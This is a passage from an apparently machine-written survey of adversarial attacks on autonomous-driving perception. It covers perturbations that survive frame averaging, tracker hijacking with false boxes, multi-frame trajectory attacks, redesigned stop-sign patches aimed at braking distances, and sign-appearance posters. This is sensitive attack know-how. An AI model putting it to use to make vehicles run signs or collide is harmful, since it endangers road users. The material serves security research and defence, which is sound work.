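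The perturbations target the encoder, the network that compresses a video before a generator uses it. Huang and colleagues measure the share of the disruption that survives a filter:

retention = ‖E(T(V′)) − E(T(V))‖² / ‖E(V′) − E(V)‖²

Here V is the clean video, V′ the protected one, T the filter and E the encoder. A retention of 0 means the filter erased the perturbation's effect, and a retention of 1 means all of it remains.

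Huang and colleagues tried seven filters, three of which are averages. One averages over two frames, one over five, and one uses Gaussian weights that fall off smoothly over about six frames on either side. If the perturbations were independent noise, these averages would leave 50%, 20% and 14% of its variance in the pixels. When the perturbation was optimised for each frame separately, retention dropped to nearly zero under all seven filters, even the two-frame average. The encoder's response evidently fell much faster than the size of the perturbation, which fits the earlier point that averaging helps because networks are not linear. Retention was higher when the perturbations in neighbouring frames were more alike.

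They then designed a perturbation to survive averaging. It consists of nine frames that repeat throughout the video, and each starts from the average of the ones before it, which keeps them similar. They optimised it to disrupt the encoder both directly and after a two-frame average. To test it, they trained a video generator on protected clips of a person and measured how closely the generated faces resembled that person. Without protection, the similarity score was 0.62. The table compares the new design with a perturbation optimised for each video without regard to consistency.

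| Filter applied to the protected clips | Similarity, perturbation without consistency | Similarity, consistent perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.160 |
| Box (equal weights) | 0.463 | 0.136 |
| Gaussian | 0.469 | 0.111 |
| Low-pass (removes fast changes) | 0.503 | 0.097 |

Without a filter, the inconsistent perturbation protected almost perfectly, and the consistent one was weaker. Each of the three filters removed most of the inconsistent perturbation's protection. The consistent one withstood all three, although its design accounted only for the two-frame average. It even seemed to protect slightly better after filtering, perhaps because the filters also blur the face.

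The comparison implies that averaging frames in a perception system forces an attacker to use a somewhat weaker perturbation. But switching to another averaging filter doesn't stop a perturbation that changes slowly from frame to frame.

### Networks that learn to combine frames

Many current systems use a network that learns how to merge frames. One example is the encoder that Huang and colleagues attacked, which can remove some constant patterns that averaging would leave in place. When they added the same optimised pattern to every frame, the encoder's output was badly disrupted at first, but later frames were recognisable. When they also froze the scene, so that every protected frame was identical, the output stayed nearly black. The encoder apparently needs differences between frames to recover the scene.

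The nine-frame perturbation got past this. Huang and colleagues had optimised both perturbations against the encoder, and they say the single pattern failed because it can't vary over time. It is unclear whether a driving system could recover a sign in the same way, since a sticker moves with the sign, which leaves less of a difference to exploit.

Learned fusion can also be much less robust to attack than an average. Hwang and colleagues tested an attack that perturbs a single frame of the clip. It cut I3D's accuracy to 0.4%, and none of the four recognisers exceeded 10%. I3D takes in 32 frames, so a plain average would have reduced the perturbation to 1/32 of its size. A network weights frames differently by position, and an attacker can look for the position where a change does the most damage. Shuffling the frames moved the altered one elsewhere and restored I3D's accuracy to 97.7%.

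In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya and colleagues (2022) also tested whether using past frames protects a detector, this time in object detection for driving. With full access to the network, they computed universal perturbations, which an attacker can add to any input without tailoring them to it. They tried faint noise over the whole image and a patch confined to a small area. Both fooled the detector, and altering only part of the image sequence was enough. This fits the earlier measurement on a 3D detector, where clean past frames only partly offset an attack on the latest one.

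Pavlitskaya and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples as well as clean ones. They generated the attacked examples with a five-step gradient attack. On two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, the retrained detector withstood both kinds of perturbation, with accuracy comparable to an unattacked model's. The detector already had access to earlier frames before it was retrained, so the improvement came from the training.

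## Voting inside an object tracker

A driving system's tracker confirms an object only after several consistent detections and drops it only after several misses. Both rules are votes over frames, but unlike a simple majority vote, they depend on what the tracker has stored from earlier frames.

### How a tracker works

A tracker stores a state for each object and updates it with every frame. A typical state contains the position, size and shape of the object's bounding box, and the speeds at which its position and size change, according to *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), a paper on making trackers confuse one object with another. The steps below follow the outline in *TrackShield* (2026), a paper on protecting trackers from overload.

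1. Predict. The tracker uses each object's estimated velocity to calculate where its box should be in the new frame. Most trackers do this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements.
2. Match. It compares the predicted boxes with the new detections and pairs those that fit best. The usual measure of fit is overlap, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.
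3. Update. It moves each matched track towards its detection and corrects the velocity as well. If the detection lies to the left of the prediction, the new velocity points further left.
4. Create. A detection without a match may be a new object. The tracker confirms it after several consistent detections.
5. Delete. A track without a match keeps moving at its last estimated velocity. The tracker deletes it after a set number of misses.

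A setting for how noisy the detections are determines how far the third step moves a track. The higher the value, the closer the filter stays to its own prediction instead of following each new detection.

ByteTrack, a tracker that *TrackShield* describes, matches detections to tracks in two rounds. It first pairs tracks with high-confidence detections, then tries to pair the remaining active tracks with low-confidence detections. A sticker that only lowers an object's confidence score may therefore fail to break an active track. But once the tracker marks a track as lost, only a high-confidence detection can revive it.

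### How many frames a hiding attack must win

Jia and colleagues write H for the number of consecutive frames needed to create a track and R for the number of misses needed to delete one. They follow a recommendation to set H to 0.2 seconds and R to 2 seconds, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. Under these settings, if the detector finds a sign in every second frame, the tracker never creates a track for it but keeps one that already exists.

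To hide a car ahead that already has a track, an attack has to work in 60 consecutive frames, because a single correct detection restarts the count. An attack that fails once in every 60 frames has a success rate of 59/60, or 98.3%, and still never deletes the track. Jia and colleagues therefore concluded that a hiding attack needs a success rate above 98%. No published attack came close. In a road test that Jia and colleagues cite, Zhao and colleagues' attack worked 72% of the time at 30 km/h.

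The outcome depends on the correlation between frames as well as the success rate. The table shows the chance that an attack succeeds in every frame of a 60-frame stretch. The last column uses the earlier two-state model of persistent errors, with an illustrative correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring frames.

| Frames in which the attack works | Wins all 60, independent failures | Wins all 60, correlated failures |
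|---|---|---|
| 72% | 1 in 360 million | 13% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 98% | 30% | 87% |

Tracking is a very strong defence if the attack's failures are scattered across the frames. But when they cluster, long runs of success become common, and an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames has an even chance of deleting the track.

The 98% figure also applies only to objects that already have a track. A sticker on a stop sign is there from the moment the sign comes into view, so it only has to prevent six detections in a row. A car at 50 km/h has about 24 frames before it has to brake. If the sticker hides the sign in 60% of frames and the errors are independent, the detector produces six consecutive detections in only about 5% of encounters, compared with 87% for an ordinary sign that it misses in 20% of frames. The creation threshold reduces phantoms but makes it easier to hide a real object.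 Looser rules, such as three detections in five frames, make hiding harder but let in more phantoms.

### Redirecting a track

Jia and colleagues found that an attacker can do more damage by moving a track than by trying to delete it. In their attack, called tracker hijacking, the attacker makes the detector lose the real box and report a false one of similar shape slightly to one side. The false box has to be close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track. Within that limit, the attacker moves it as far as possible in the chosen direction:

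maximise over δ: M(detection + δ, track), subject to M ≤ λ

Here δ is the shift, M is the cost of matching the shifted box to the track, and λ is the highest matching cost the tracker accepts. The false box must also overlap the patch, because a patch influences nearby detections most easily.

A simplified example shows why a few frames are enough. A car's box is 100 pixels wide and stationary in the image. The tracker accepts matches with an overlap of at least 0.3. At each update, it moves the track by half the gap between prediction and detection, and changes the velocity by a fifth of the gap per frame.

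In the first attacked frame, the false box appears 50 pixels to the left of the real one. Their overlap is 50/150, or 0.33, so the tracker accepts the false box. The track moves 25 pixels left and gains a leftward velocity of 10 pixels per frame, so the next prediction is 35 pixels off. If the attack stopped here, the real box would still overlap the prediction by 0.48, and the tracker would recover.

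Instead, the attacker places a second false box 50 pixels to the left of the new prediction. The track is now 60 pixels off and moving at 20 pixels per frame. The next prediction overlaps the real box by only 0.11, so the tracker no longer matches the two, even though the detector is working correctly again. Ten frames later, the false track has moved two more car widths to the left.

A single false box would have been enough if the attacker had then hidden the car for two frames. The track would have drifted 10 pixels further in each frame, until its overlap with the real box fell to 0.29. Jia and colleagues likewise note that their attack needs the false box only in the first frame and can suppress detections after that.

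The attack exploits the tracker's use of velocity to bridge gaps between detections. With R at 60 frames, the false track can last for two seconds after its last match. The real car needs six new detections to get its own track, which takes 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres at 50 km/h.

### What the experiment found

Jia and colleagues hand-picked 20 clips from a random 100 in Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of driving videos recorded at 30 frames a second. In ten, the attacker tries to move a parked car's track into the road, which could cause an emergency stop. In the other ten, the attacker tries to move the track of a car ahead out of the way, which could cause a collision. They counted an attack as successful if, once it stopped, the tracker could no longer match the target's real box to any existing track.

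They used the YOLOv3 detector, matched boxes by overlap, and tracked them with a Kalman filter. They tested the recommended thresholds and a much shorter pair (R = 5 frames, H = 2). They also varied the noise setting from 0.001 to 10, because driving systems usually set it between 0.01 and 10.

Within that usual range, hijacking took two to three consecutive frames on average, whatever the thresholds. With three attacked frames, it succeeded nearly every time. An attack that only suppressed detections succeeded in at most about 25% of clips until it could fool the detector for R frames in a row. When it succeeded with fewer frames, it was because the camera car changed direction while the target was missing, so the target reappeared away from its predicted position.

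Attacking one frame was enough in 50% of cases with the noise setting at 0.1 and in 30% with it at 0.01. The higher setting gives new detections less weight, so reducing their weight did not make the tracker safer in this comparison. Parked cars were easier targets than moving ones because they already drift outwards in the image as the camera car approaches, and a false velocity towards the road differs more from that motion.

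The experiment was entirely digital, and the attacker knew the detector's internal workings. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that Jia and colleagues entered the false boxes' positions by hand instead of producing them with adversarial patches. When Ma and colleagues generated patches by the method in the earlier paper's appendix, they hijacked the track in only 20.69% of digital tests and in none of their physical ones.

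If their account is right, the near-perfect result shows how easily a tracker goes wrong once an attacker controls the detector's output, but it is much weaker evidence of how easily an attacker can gain that control.

### A brief attack on a real car

Ma and colleagues built a stronger attack on the same principle. Their search first makes the false box appear and the real one disappear, and only then adjusts the false box's position, because these aims interfered with each other when pursued together. They also calculate where on the car the patch works best. Across four detectors, four trackers and two driving datasets, the attack succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests and needed 2.8 frames on average.

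Apollo's tracker was the hardest to hijack, requiring an average of 3.2 frames, but the attack still succeeded in about 97% of tests. Ma and colleagues also found that 87% of the 15 best trackers with published code on MOT17, a standard benchmark for tracking pedestrians, use the same kind of creation and deletion thresholds.

The physical tests used a screen mounted on the back of a car, with four or five attack frames inserted into an ordinary advertisement. The hijack worked in 79% of tests on average. In a simulator running Apollo's driving software, the attack caused collisions in 72.5% of runs and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3%.

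Unlike a sticker, a screen lets the attacker show a different image at each moment. It also avoids much of the difficulty of designing one pattern that works at many distances. The attack has to work only briefly, when the view is favorable, and the tracker then prolongs the effect.

It is less clear whether a printed patch would be enough. In the 2024 preprint of *ControlLoc* by Ma, Wang and colleagues, printed patches succeeded in 77.5% of physical tests, but the published version says static patches are not enough. Both versions assume the attacker knows the detector in detail. The attacker needs to know much less about the tracker, mainly how much overlap it requires for a match.

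### When one false frame is not enough

After tracking, trajectory prediction uses other vehicles' recent positions to estimate where they will go next. *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that a predictor easily filters out an attack on a single frame. The researchers attacked a system based on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, by placing small pieces of cardboard near a parked vehicle. The cardboard shifts the vehicle's detected position, and the predictor may then wrongly expect the vehicle to pull out.

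The predictor used five past states of the vehicle. An earlier attack aimed to falsify only the latest state, while Yu and colleagues chose positions for the cardboard to falsify five consecutive states. They compared the two attacks in 50 hand-picked scenes from the nuScenes dataset and counted a collision if the two vehicles overlapped at any of the next six time steps.

| Measure | Attack on one frame | Attack on five frames |
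|---|---|---|
| Collision rate at the planned moment | 42% | 64% |
| Collision rate averaged over four time steps | 26% | 53% |
| Collision rate with an unfamiliar predictor | 28% | 26% |

The single-frame attack was effective at the planned moment, but it depended on precise timing and position. Without an attack, the average distance between the parked vehicle's predicted path and the car's planned path was 8.9 metres. The single-frame attack reduced it to 7.2 metres, but if the car was 10 centimetres from the planned position, the distance rose to 10.3 metres. The five-frame attack kept the distance at or below 7.5 metres even when the car was a metre off. This advantage did not carry over to a predictor the attacker hadn't prepared for, as the last row of the table shows.

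Tracker hijacking differs because the tracker and the predictor use past states differently. The predictor recalculates its forecast from a short list of states, so one false state is used alongside four correct ones and soon drops off the list. A Kalman filter calculates each new state from the last one, so a false velocity remains until enough matched detections correct it. Hijacking prevents that correction by moving the track away from the real object. A hijacked track could also give the predictor a series of consistent false states, the lasting disturbance that Yu and colleagues had to produce with cardboard.

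### Trackers with learned memory

Some newer trackers replace the Kalman filter with a neural network that carries a learned description of each object from frame to frame. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues tested five of them in *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026). They note that this memory smooths out isolated errors, but that a corrupted description also affects later descriptions calculated from it.

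One attack fills the tracker's limited slots with false objects that persist. The other makes each object's description as unlike its previous one as possible, so the tracker can no longer recognize it as the same object. The table compares the better of the two with older attacks, using a standard score from 0 to 100 that measures how well the tracker finds objects and keeps their identities.

| Tracker and pedestrian dataset | No attack | Older hijacking attack | Older attack with false boxes | Better of the new attacks |
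|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR, MOT17 | 58.6 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| MOTRv2, MOT20 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 29.3 | 29.6 |
| MeMOTR, MOT20 | 69.6 | 57.2 | 62.5 | 37.7 |

Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for older trackers don't work on the newer kind. The hijacking result on MOTRv2 supports this conclusion, but hijacking harmed MOTR as much as the new attacks did. Producing false boxes was also as effective as the new attacks on two of the three trackers. The clearest case for attacking memory directly is MeMOTR, which has a long-term memory.

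In one example, Bouzidi and colleagues altered a single frame of a video, and the tracker MeMOTR lost every pedestrian in the next frame. It did not start creating new tracks until 15 frames after the attack, although all the frames in between were clean. A single example doesn't show how often failures last this long. Computing the perturbation took about three seconds per frame on a graphics card, so an attacker could not do it live.

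The paper also claims that conventional trackers contain errors better because they match objects again in every frame. This is only partly true, because the matching uses predicted positions that depend on stored velocities, and that dependence makes hijacking possible.

### Attempts to harden trackers

In a preprint, Ma and colleagues tested five ways of filtering images before detection, including compression and added noise. A strong median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it, blocked some hijacks but also made ordinary detection less accurate.

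*Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (2025) points out that a Kalman filter's estimates can drift from the truth if measurement errors are not independent. The paper reports better results in difficult scenes with a reformulated filter that is numerically more stable. This is useful against accidental errors, but a hijacker chooses false boxes that the tracker will accept as normal measurements.

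*Robustifying 3D Perception via Least-Squares Graphs for Multi-Agent Object Tracking* (2025) combines detections from several vehicles before the filter uses them. This is more promising against a patch, because the patch would have to produce matching errors from several viewpoints at once. Sharing tracks also creates risks. *Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking* (2026) shows that an attacker in a network of trackers can take over another object's identity, even with a track that makes physically implausible jumps.

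Better detection can't stop every attack on a tracker. The attack in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks* moves a real object along a path that makes the tracker assign it another object's identity. Every detection is correct, so there is no false box to filter out.

### Errors that outlast their cause

A sticker and a hijack can both make a system wrong for many frames in a row. The sticker's errors are correlated because the sticker stays in the input, and they stop once the sign is out of view. Errors from a hijack are correlated because the system stores a false state, so the tracker's output remains wrong even though the detector is right again after a few frames.

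Engineers can tell whether a false track comes from the tracker's memory or from the images by clearing the memory and replaying the frames after the first error. If the false track doesn't return, it came from memory. If the detector makes the same mistake again, the cause is still in the images.

Error rates measured at the detector miss almost all of the errors caused by a false track that persists after a hijack. Suppose a hijack affects 3 of 90 frames and leaves a false track for 60 frames. The detector is wrong in about 3% of frames, while the tracker is wrong in about two thirds of them. The formulas for correlated votes take the errors in individual frames as given, but here most of the errors arise when the tracker combines frames.

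A shorter memory limits this damage. With R at 5 frames and H at 2, the false track lasts about 0.17 seconds instead of 2, and the real car gets a new track after 0.07 seconds instead of 0.2. But Jia and colleagues found that hijacking was just as easy with these settings. Hiding an object becomes far easier, because the attack needs to succeed in only five consecutive frames. An attack that works in 72% of frames would succeed in five in a row 19% of the time even if its failures were independent. A longer memory, such as the one some commercial cars have for traffic signs, protects better against hiding but keeps a false object for longer.

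## Whole driving systems and commercial cars under test

Attack papers usually report the share of frames in which an altered sign fools the detector. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks that hide a stop sign from the detector in individual frames also make a complete driving system run the sign. In their simulation, previously published attacks never did.

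### Running a stop sign in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested three attacks: RP2, FTE (from the 2022 paper *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*), and the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*. None of the original teams could supply code, so Wang's team rebuilt RP2 and FTE from the papers and, for the third attack, printed the sign images that Zhao's group had shared. Their version of RP2 hid the sign in 61.0% of frames, close to the 63.5% in the original paper.

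The researchers placed the full-size signs at the roadside and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, along the line a car would drive. They split this stretch into nine ranges and ran the detectors on at least 400 frames from each. In a driving simulator, they then deleted the sign's detections at random, at the rate measured for each range. If an attack hid the sign in 60% of the filmed frames, each simulated detection in that range had a 60% chance of being deleted. The remaining detections went to a Kalman filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and a standard speed controller. The simulated car approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

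The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over the nine ranges, depending on the attack and the detector. But at speeds where the car obeyed a clean sign, it never crossed the stop line with the attacks either.

This is because of where the attacks worked. The table shows how often YOLO v5 missed a clean sign, the original FTE sign, and a later redesign by Wang and colleagues.

| Distance | Clean sign missed | Original FTE sign missed | Redesigned sign missed |
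|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 to 15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15 to 20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20 to 25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25 to 30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30 to 35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 35 to 40 m | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 to 45 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 35 mph the simulated car needs about 20 metres to stop. YOLO v5 almost never detected the original sign beyond 30 metres, but it did so in 88% of frames between 20 and 25 metres. The tracker was therefore already tracking the sign before the car had to brake.

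The averages also count frames as attack successes when the detector would have missed even a clean sign. RP2 had the highest average, 71% against YOLO v2. But by the paper's detection rates, averaged the same way, YOLO v2 missed a clean sign in 66% of frames because it found nothing beyond 20 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

### Aiming at the stretch that matters

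Wang and colleagues blame two features of the earlier designs. Attackers using expectation over transformation had sampled the sign's size in pixels uniformly, but a car moving at constant speed does not see sizes uniformly. The sign's width in the image is s = Lf/D, where L is its real width, f the focal length and D the distance. If the camera takes η frames a second and the car drives at speed v, the number of frames per pixel of width is

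η · L · f / (v · s²)

As a car approaches a sign, the sign appears small in far more frames than it appears large. For a 75-centimetre sign and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the image is 15 pixels wide at 50 metres, 30 at 25 metres and 188 at 4 metres. The sign is 15 to 30 pixels wide in more than half the frames of that approach, but an attacker who samples image widths uniformly takes only 9% of the samples from that range.

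Attackers also made the mistake of choosing a range of distances without considering which ones affect the car. Inside the braking distance it is too late to stop, and beyond a certain distance the detector misses even a clean sign, so only the distances in between matter. In a test with RP2 in pure simulation, a pattern optimised for signs 30 to 416 pixels wide worked in 99% of frames within 5 metres, where it could no longer affect the stop, but in at most 1% between 10 and 20 metres. A pattern optimised only for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide worked in 68% to 81% of frames between 10 and 20 metres.

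When Wang and colleagues corrected both faults, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of trials on average, compared with 20% to 28% when they corrected only one. The redesigned FTE sign caused a violation in every trial at 35 mph and in 80% at 30 mph. At 25 mph it caused no violations at first, and a further adjustment raised the rate to only 10%. A faster car has to detect the sign from farther away, where it looks smaller and is easier to hide.

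The share of all frames in which an attack hides the sign is a poor predictor of violations. RP2 hid the sign in 71% of frames and caused no violations at 25 mph, while the redesigned FTE attack hid it in 62% and caused a violation every time at 35 mph.

The finding that earlier attacks never worked holds only for hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared. When the car braked at 3.4, its stopping distance from 35 mph grew to about 36 metres, and the original FTE sign caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. In a separate test on pedestrians, an earlier attack printed on a T-shirt also led to collisions in 47% of runs, which the redesign raised to 82%.

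The simulation is also limited by its random deletions, which make errors within each range independent. In one pairing at 30 mph, YOLO v3 found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before the car had to brake. That stretch lasts about seven frames at 20 frames a second. If errors were independent, the detector would miss the sign in all seven about once in 13 million approaches. If one condition, such as the light, determined the result for all seven, the detector would miss the sign in every frame in nearly one approach in ten. The simulation can't model such a shared cause, and ten real runs would probably not have settled the matter, since an event with a 9.6% probability fails to occur in ten tries 36% of the time.

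### Four cars on a parking deck

The earlier study simulated an attacker who knew the detector, and it tested no real cars. Its first author, Ningfei Wang, addressed both points with a partly different team in the 2024 study that discovered spatial memorization. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models without saying which four they tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Of the tested cars, which they call C1 to C4, C1 recognizes only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize only speed limit signs, and C2 recognizes both.

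They estimate that their results apply to at least 33% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is generous because they count all sales of all five brands, including the one they did not test, and so assume that every model of a brand reads signs the same way.

The team used the same three attacks. They didn't know the cars' software, so they used transfer attacks, optimising each attack separately against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relying on the resulting pattern to fool the car too. Three attacks, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations, and they ran each three times.

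The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, with a stop sign or a 25 mph sign at the roadside. The car started about 50 metres away and drove at 5 mph, the speed limit there. Wang and colleagues judged attacks by what the car displayed rather than by counting frames. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign.

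The cars displayed the clean signs in every run. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 never worked and two worked all three times, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks.

| Attack | Transfer success in its original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
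| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successes hid the stop sign from C2, which read every altered speed limit sign correctly. FTE had the best published record, including a success against a commercial car, but it failed in every test. Part of the gap between the published and new results may come from the reproduction, because the team had to rebuild all three methods without the original code.

The low speed probably also made it harder to hide the sign, because the attack has to work for the whole time the car could otherwise read it. If a car can first read a clean sign from 30 metres, it has 13 seconds to do so at 5 mph but less than 2 seconds at 35 mph.

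### What the cars remember

Wang and colleagues suspected that memory explained part of the result. They parked each car, showed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. If the car still had the sign in memory, its display would drop the stop sign or start showing the speed limit as it passed the empty spot.

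C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even when it was in view for one second followed by a one-minute wait, which is 20 times as long as a typical tracker's memory. C1 did not keep it in memory in any run.

It is sensible for a car to store a speed limit and show it later, because the limit applies from the sign onwards. But storage also means that an attacker can make a false sign appear by succeeding once, while hiding a real sign requires succeeding at every moment when the car could otherwise read and store it.

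Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, however. All six combinations failed against C1, which has no spatial memory, and both successes were against a car that has one. Patterns that do not transfer to a car's software fail whether or not the car has a memory, and it is unclear from the parking-deck results how many of the 28 failures had that cause.

### Two formulas for a car with a memory

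The usual success rate averages over the car's whole approach to a sign, and Wang and colleagues use an example to show why this misleads. Suppose an attack never works in the first of two segments of the approach and always works in the second, for an average of 50%. A hiding attack with this pattern fails every time, because the car detects the real sign in the first segment and stores it. An appearing attack with the same pattern succeeds every time, because the car stores the false sign in the second segment.

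They therefore divide the approach into segments just long enough for the car to store a sign. If that takes t seconds at speed v, each segment is v · t metres long. With f₁ to fₘ as the attack's success rates in the m segments, the rates for the whole system are

SysHA = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ (hiding attack)

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ) (appearing attack)

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five segments, a hiding attack, which must succeed in all five, works in 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of approaches. An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one segment, so it works in 96.9%.

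When Wang and colleagues re-evaluated earlier work in this way, the attack success rate against a detector the attacker knows fell from about 56% to about 7%. The ranking of attacks also changed. A paper's hiding attack could look easier than its appearing attack by the old measure but turn out much harder by the new one. Some design improvements that had raised the old measure by more than 20 percentage points raised the new one by about one point.

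The 2023 simulation's results by distance range show how an average can fall so far. The next table gives that study's success rates for RP2 against YOLO v2. The last row applies the SysHA formula to those rates, treating each range as one segment.

| Distance | RP2, original | RP2, redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 41.8% | 36.1% |
| 5 to 10 m | 10.0% | 65.8% |
| 10 to 15 m | 23.8% | 88.0% |
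| 15 to 20 m | 65.4% | 100% |
| 20 to 25 m | 99.9% | 100% |
| 25 to 45 m (four ranges) | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the nine ranges | 71.2% | 87.8% |
| Hidden throughout (SysHA) | 0.65% | 20.9% |

The original attack succeeds almost perfectly over more than half the distance, and a few weak ranges near the sign undo it.

SysHA can also understate the danger. In the simulation, the redesigned RP2 sign caused a violation in all ten runs at 25 mph, although the formula gives it only 20.9%. The formula counts a sign as found if the car reads it at any point before passing, which is fair when the car only has to show the sign on its dashboard. But reading the sign in the last 10 metres is too late for a car that has to stop by itself. Without those 10 metres, the product for the redesigned sign rises to 88%.

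### If the segments succeed together

Multiplying the segments' rates is correct only if the attack succeeds in each segment independently of the others. Majority voting relies on the same assumption about frames. The objection and the figures below are not from the paper.

The attack with a 50% success rate in each of five segments might work whenever the sun is behind the car and never otherwise. It would then succeed in all five segments in half of the approaches and in none in the other half. The hiding and appearing attacks would each succeed in 50% of approaches, rather than the 3.1% and 96.9% expected if the segments were independent. The middle row of the table shows a less extreme case.

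| How the segments succeed | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 50% each | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% each in half of all approaches, 10% each in the rest | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| All together or not at all | 50% | 50% |

When a car remembers signs, correlated errors across frames help an attacker who is trying to hide a sign, because the attack must succeed in an unbroken run of frames and correlation makes such a run more likely. They hurt an attacker who is trying to make a false sign appear, because that attack has to succeed only once, and at least one success is more likely when the attempts are independent.

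The formulas also give odd results when speed changes. Halving the speed doubles the number of segments in the same approach, which lowers SysHA for the 50% attack from 3.1% to 0.1%. But most of the slower car's extra readings of the sign repeat the previous one, just as the extra frames from a faster camera do.

Part of the asymmetry between hiding and appearing attacks holds even if the segments of an approach are not independent. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, so its success rate over whole approaches can't exceed the rate in its weakest segment. An appearing attack needs only one segment, so its rate can't be lower than in its strongest. The original RP2 sign worked in 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. If that is also its success rate for the segment, the sign stays hidden throughout in at most 10% of approaches, however strongly the segments are correlated. Its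 71% average is therefore misleading whether or not the segments are independent, but the right figure could be anywhere from 0.65% to 10%.

Success in the parking-deck tests clearly depended on the combination of pattern, car and sign rather than on luck in each run, but this is only weak evidence that segments within one approach succeed together. Each combination succeeded in either none or all of its three runs. If all 90 runs had been independent with the same chance of success, the six successes would have fallen into two complete sets of three about once in 1.4 million times.

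The 28 failures are the least informative, because a hiding attack that did only moderately well in each segment would fail all three times under either assumption. The two successes are more informative. If C2 could read a clean sign from 30 metres, it had about 13 one-second chances to store it at 5 mph. If segments were independent, an attack would need to succeed in each one about 98% of the time to have an even chance of hiding the sign on all three approaches. Either these patterns almost always worked on C2, or their successes were correlated across segments.

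This is consistent with strong correlation, but three runs are too few to prove it. A combination that succeeds in half of all approaches would still give the same result in all three runs a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate statistical significance for single combinations, because it wasn't practical to repeat each one outdoors 30 or more times. A better test would be to drive several dozen times past one pattern that has moderate success at every distance, then compare the share of approaches in which it keeps the object hidden throughout with the product of its success rates in the individual distance segments.

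### Making a sign appear

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested an appearance attack on two production cars. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to design posters that look like logos or street art but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% took the images for real signs.

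The posters imitated a 5 km/h speed limit and a "children crossing" sign. The team placed them in front of the car or to the side, drove each car past them ten times per set-up on a sunny afternoon, and watched the display from the back seat. Between runs they moved the car away to clear the last sign from its memory. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs.

The formulas predict this asymmetry between appearing attacks (97%) and hiding attacks (6.67%). But the two tests used different cars, signs and attacks, so memory may account for only part of the difference. DiffSign also transfers between detectors far better than older methods. In digital tests, its stop sign posters fooled eight detectors 83% of the time on average. An older appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* fooled the detector it was made for 99% of the time and the other seven at most 20%.

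Ma and colleagues invoke spatial memorization for a case they did not try on a car. At night, their stop sign poster fooled YOLO v5 in only 47.8% of frames, but they argue that a car with a memory would still be fooled every time. At that rate, the formula gives a 96% chance of fooling the detector at least once in five independent segments, and 48% if the segments are fully correlated. But their claim has better support than the average suggests, because the poster lost most of its effect at long range. If it works almost always at short range, a car with a memory will store the false sign there, whether or not the errors are correlated.

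A single success may come too late to matter if the car has to react before it reaches the sign. In a driving simulator, DiffSign's poster made the car stop in all ten runs, while three versions of previous appearing attacks never did. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to range. In their outdoor footage, YOLO v3 recognised DiffSign's poster from 30 metres but the older pattern only from about 15, too late to change what the car did. A late success works as well as an early one when the target is a speed limit that the car displays only after passing the sign.

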